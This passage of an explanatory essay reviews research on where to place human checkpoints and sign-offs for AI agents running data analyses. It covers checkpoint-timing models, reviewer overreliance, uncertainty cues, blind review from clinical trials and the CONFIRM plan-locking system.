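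A uniform detection rate is unrealistic too. A reviewer who ran the experiment might catch most bad exclusions but hardly any mistakes in the standard errors. The four checkpoints should therefore go to decisions that are likely to be wrong and that the reviewer knows enough to judge. Risky decisions outside the reviewer's knowledge need a different reviewer or an automatic check. The formula also doesn't count the benefit of catching omissions that never appear on any screen.

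### Placing checkpoints to save time

An error made early in a run can spoil everything after it, so when a checkpoint happens matters as well as what it covers. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated which checkpoints would save users the most time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial and open-source agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel, turning invoices into a spreadsheet and editing an image. On four of the tasks, participants could check the work only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked this.

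Most of them handled errors in the same way. They compared the final result with what they had asked for, and if it looked wrong, they read the log from the beginning until they found the first mistake. Then they told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work from that step. Zhou and colleagues call this the confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo pattern.

In 5 of the 40 trials, people failed to identify an error. In three of the five, they knew the result was wrong but could not find where the error had started, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself later. The agent's log did not always help. In the hotel task, it recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed that the agent had selected 9 July.

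Zhou and colleagues then turned the pattern into a calculation. Each step has a probability of being right, and once one step goes wrong, every later step counts as wrong too. If the user checks and all is well, every step up to that point counts as settled. If something is wrong, the user searches forward from the last settled step, and the agent redoes the work from the first mistake. The expected time for a stretch of work therefore has these parts:

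- the time to check the latest result
- if the result is right, the expected time for the remaining steps
- if it is wrong, the time to find the first mistake, correct it and redo the steps since, plus the expected time for everything after the last correct step

When a result is wrong, the calculation considers each step where the first mistake could have happened and weights the time by the probability that it happened there. A program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and finds for each step the next checkpoint that minimises the expected time from that step. The time spent explaining a correction doesn't affect where the checkpoints go, because the user has to correct every mistake whenever it is found.

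An image-editing task shows why intermediate checks can save time. It has 12 steps, each with a 91% chance of being right, so the whole run is right only about 32% of the time. If the user checks after three steps, there is a 75% chance that everything so far is right. If something is wrong, the user has only three steps to search and the agent has at most three to redo.

The best spacing depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated 16-step task, the program placed a checkpoint after nearly every step when each step had at most a 70% chance of being right. Above 80%, the number of checkpoints fell rapidly, and at 99% only the final check remained. When a few steps were much more error-prone than the others, the program placed more checkpoints among them. PISTA's rule of halting when the data or the logic changes doesn't require estimates of each step's reliability, but it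 doesn't distinguish risky changes from safe ones.

A single check at the end is sensible if mistakes will be obvious then and will take only time to fix. The calculation assumes both, because its user never misses an error at a check and it counts only time. Neither assumption holds for the exclusion of the twelve slow people in the reaction-time study, which produces a plausible result and leads to a false conclusion if nobody notices. To apply to sign-off, the calculation would have to multiply the benefit of each check by the detection rate and add the loss from errors that get through. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting more than time in future work and requiring a checkpoint for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

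### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their checkpoint placement on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent, with fixed timing and planted mistakes, shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with only a final check.

With intermediate checkpoints, average time fell from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people (81%) preferred them. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People also spent 38% less time on each check, because they had fewer steps to consider.

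Zhou and colleagues do not report accuracy or a detection rate. In the survey, 81% agreed that the intermediate checkpoints reduced errors, but nobody counted the errors respondents missed. The comparison shows only that these checkpoints beat a single check at the end, so checking every third step might have done equally well.

The test is a loose guide to data analysis. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so people had good reason to look hard at every checkpoint. Each step took 10 or 20 seconds, so they stayed at the screen. If an agent runs for an hour while its user is in a meeting, each checkpoint would cause a longer delay, because the agent would sit idle until the user came back. The early saving also came partly from redoing less work, so it would shrink in a system that reruns only the affected parts of an analysis.

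Intuition can be a poor guide to risk. In the survey, many participants thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, but the agent often failed at it. Someone who considers a data exclusion to be routine may be making the same mistake.

### What makes people check

So far, the detection rate has been treated as fixed, but it depends partly on how hard reviewers choose to look. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain. They tested this with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

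People accepted more wrong suggestions from the AI on medium mazes than on easy ones. In some versions, the AI also highlighted its route through the maze, and a wrong route always passed through a wall. With the highlighting, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions only on the hardest mazes, where checking without it took the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on medium mazes too. A written version of the route ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, because following it took so much effort.

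The best display made the error obvious by turning the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, but that group had only 15 people. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent.

In the formula, reducing T can also raise d, because people are more willing to do a check that takes less effort. When an agent excludes people for slow responses, the equivalent of the blue line is the number of people removed from each group. The maze is a favorable test of explanations, because the explanation always revealed the mistake to anyone who followed it. But an agent's reason for an exclusion can be consistent and still rest on a false belief about why people were slow.

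The bonus experiment also bears on L, which is the loss to the organisation, because reviewers respond to their own gains and losses. A signer who gets no reward for catching an error but gets complaints for delaying a report will check less carefully than the formula assumes. A larger L therefore does not by itself raise the detection rate.

### Cues about where to look

Choosing checkpoints by risk requires an estimate of the risk, and the agent is an obvious source. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether people make better use of an AI's answers when they can see how uncertain the AI is. They had 192 people without medical jobs each judge eight answers to difficult medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty cues. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or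 shading on individual words.

None of the cues significantly improved accuracy. People without cues judged 66% of the answers correctly, and the other groups between 62% and 65%. The word-level shading made people agree with the AI more often (73% against 67%). The step-level scores reduced the share of answers for which people clicked on a source from 56% to 32%.

Of the three, step-level scores are the closest to a confidence figure beside each analytic decision, so the fall in checking is a bad sign for that design. People may have felt they already knew from the scores what was reliable. The scores came from the language model itself, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that such models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. Better scores might help more. A designer can still use an agent's stated confidence to place checkpoints without showing it to the reviewer, but should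 also check whether that confidence was lower on decisions the agent got wrong in the past.

Cues may work better when the reviewer has a fixed number of checks. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 people two AI-written texts to verify before passing them to a teammate, with five checks for each text. In one text, every sentence was labelled as having low, medium or high support. In the other, the U-Lens system marked specific doubtful points, ranked them and explained what might be wrong with each.

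With the labels, people used an average of 1.75 of their five checks on passages that contained no error. With U-Lens, they used 0.13, and the whole task took 22 minutes instead of 29. Although almost every check with U-Lens was aimed at a real error, people judged only 72.5% of the checked points correctly. The figure with the labels was 62.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The ranking raised p, the chance that a checked item was wrong, but did not clearly improve d.

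The ranking also drew attention away from the parts it left unmarked. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence", though another spent extra time looking through the unmarked parts in case the system had missed something. In the twelve-decision example, a risky decision labelled routine goes unchecked in the same way, which is another reason for a few random checks.

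A tool like U-Lens would also be harder to build for analytic decisions than for facts. Mei and colleagues trained U-Lens's ranking on about 7,000 passages that a language model had labelled with the help of web searches, but nobody can look up whether it was right to exclude some of the data. An organisation would have to collect its own record of decisions that reviewers later overturned, and this record would leave out the errors that everyone missed.

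### Approval before anyone sees the results

In tests by Zhou and colleagues, people judged a step by whether its outcome matched what they had asked for. That works for a shopping basket, but when an analysis tests a hypothesis, nobody knows the right outcome in advance. A reviewer who approves a decision because the result looks right is assuming the answer that the analysis is supposed to find.

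In the reaction-time study, the exclusion determines whether the treated group looks faster or slower. If the experimenter has to choose before seeing either result, they can go only on what they know about the participants. Once they have seen the results, they also know which choice supports the hypothesis, and they may sincerely find the reasons for that choice more convincing.

Letting a reviewer choose among analyses after seeing the results can considerably increase false findings, even when every option is defensible. Suppose a treatment does nothing and each of three reasonable analyses has a 5% chance of finding an effect by accident. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one found an effect would be 14%. Analyses of the same data are never independent, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still be above 5%.

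No trial appears to have compared sign-off before and after people see the results, so the size of this effect on approvers is unknown. Hiding the results can also make mistakes harder to catch, because a strange result is often what reveals them. The participant who thought that 2,800 flights in a day was too many found a problem that way. But people tend to look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them, which can bias an analysis even if every mistake they fix is real. A compromise is to settle the analytic decisions before the results appear, then let reviewers correct only plain errors and note that they made those corrections after seeing the results.

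### Blind review in clinical trials

Clinical trials have long had a procedure for this, called blind review. *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the FDA's edition of the international guideline ICH E9, describes it. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat them know who is receiving the drug. Once the data are complete, but before anyone reveals who was in which group, statisticians inspect the data and settle the details of the analysis.

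The statisticians can see how many values are missing, how skewed the measurements are and which patients violated the trial protocol, but not which choice would favour the drug. ECRIN's *ICH Statistical Principles for clinical trials E9*, a summary by a European clinical research network, lists blind review together with finalising the analysis plan and documenting any departures from it. A document from EFSPI (2024), the European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, gives an example. Some analyses leave out patients with major protocol violations, so the statisticians should classify every violation as major or minor before they break the blind. Otherwise, they could call a violation major because the patient did badly on the drug.

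An agent could prepare the same kind of review for the reaction-time study. At the checkpoint, it would show the experimenter all 200 reaction times without the group column, point out the twelve above two seconds, and ask which people to leave out and why. But the experimenter also needs to know that ten of the twelve were in one group, which a fully blind display hides.

Coded labels solve most of this. The screen could show that the rule removes ten people from group A and two from group B, without saying which group had the treatment. The reviewer would see that the exclusion is uneven and makes group A look faster, but not whether it helps or hurts the hypothesis. The labels would fail if they were easy to guess, for example because the experimenter remembered that the groups had different sizes, or because the treatment had a well-known effect on reaction times. The agent could withhold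 the key until someone had signed off on the exclusion.

### CONFIRM: a plan that nobody can change afterwards

Deciding on an analysis before seeing the results is a stronger safeguard if something enforces the decision. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for agents that analyse brain scans. A language model turns the research question into a detailed plan that names the outcome, the expected direction of the effect, the covariates, the datasets and the number of tests the agent may run. Before reading any outcome data, the system locks the plan and computes a hash from it, a short code that would be different if the plan were later changed.

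Ordinary programs then run the analysis, and five fixed checks decide whether the agent may report the finding. The checks test whether

- the effect survives correction for every test tried
- the groups differ by site, scanner or software in a way that the model ignores
- the sample is large enough
- at least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses agree
- the effect appears again in separate data

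Users choose how many of the checks a finding has to pass, and they make this choice before they see any results.

Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on 150 claims, each with a deliberate flaw, and it accepted at most 3% of them. The four comparison methods, which included language models acting as judges, accepted 23% to 38%. These methods did worst when patients and healthy volunteers were mostly scanned at different sites, so that a difference between scanners could look like a difference between brains. They accepted 79% to 100% of these claims, even though the judges had received figures showing the problem.

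The comparison somewhat favours CONFIRM, because most of the flaws break a rule that one of its checks enforces. CONFIRM's strictest setting also rejected 59% of the claims that the published literature supports. However, 87% of those rejected claims did not appear again in the second dataset, so many of the rejections may have been justified. The results show that a system can hold an agent to its plan, but not that people approve more carefully when they decide first, because Wei and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

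Locking a plan also locks in its mistakes. If the plan adjusts for something that the treatment changed, the hash only proves that nobody altered the plan. CONFIRM's confound check covers just four measured variables: site, scanner, magnet strength and software version. A human sign-off would therefore fit best just before the lock, when the reviewer can use their knowledge of the study and cannot yet be swayed by the results.

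### Decisions that only the data reveal

A plan cannot settle everything in advance. An agent may discover only after opening the file that a tenth of the ages are missing, that one site recorded times in milliseconds, or that a model won't run because one category has only two people in it. Stopping for a new sign-off at each surprise would soon undo the benefit of having few checkpoints.

The experimenter can plan for some surprises by approving rules in advance. One rule could be that the agent takes logarithms if the reaction times of both groups together are strongly skewed, as long as the plan defines "strongly". The agent then stops only for cases that no rule covers. This also makes the early checkpoint more useful, because one approval settles several later decisions. But a reviewer can't judge such a rule well without some idea of what the data will look like, and pilot data or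 an earlier study would help.

Other problems appear only after the analysis has run. CONFIRM rejected a claim that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. The version of the software that processed the scans was associated with age, and the plan had not adjusted for it. The language model proposed three revised plans. The system rejected one because it restricted the analysis to a subgroup the rules did not allow. The other two adjusted for the software version, passed all five checks, and held up on previously unused data.

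CONFIRM limits this kind of second attempt. The original claim remains rejected, and the agent cannot change the question, the expected direction, the datasets or the pass marks, or drop a covariate. Each additional attempt makes the significance test stricter, and the revised plan has to pass on held-out data.

The last requirement mattered a great deal. Wei and colleagues had the model revise 215 rejected claims, and only 17% of the revised plans that reached the held-out data were supported there. The held-out test was demanding, since only 25% of the claims that CONFIRM had accepted the first time passed the strictest standard again. Even so, when a revised claim holds up on the data that prompted the revision, that is weak evidence for it.

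Few experiments have enough data to split. Splitting the 200 people in the reaction-time study would leave 50 per group in each half, which may be too few to detect a modest effect. If the experimenter realises only after seeing the results that the slow responses need a decision, the honest course is to report the analysis both ways and note in the sign-off that the decision came afterwards.
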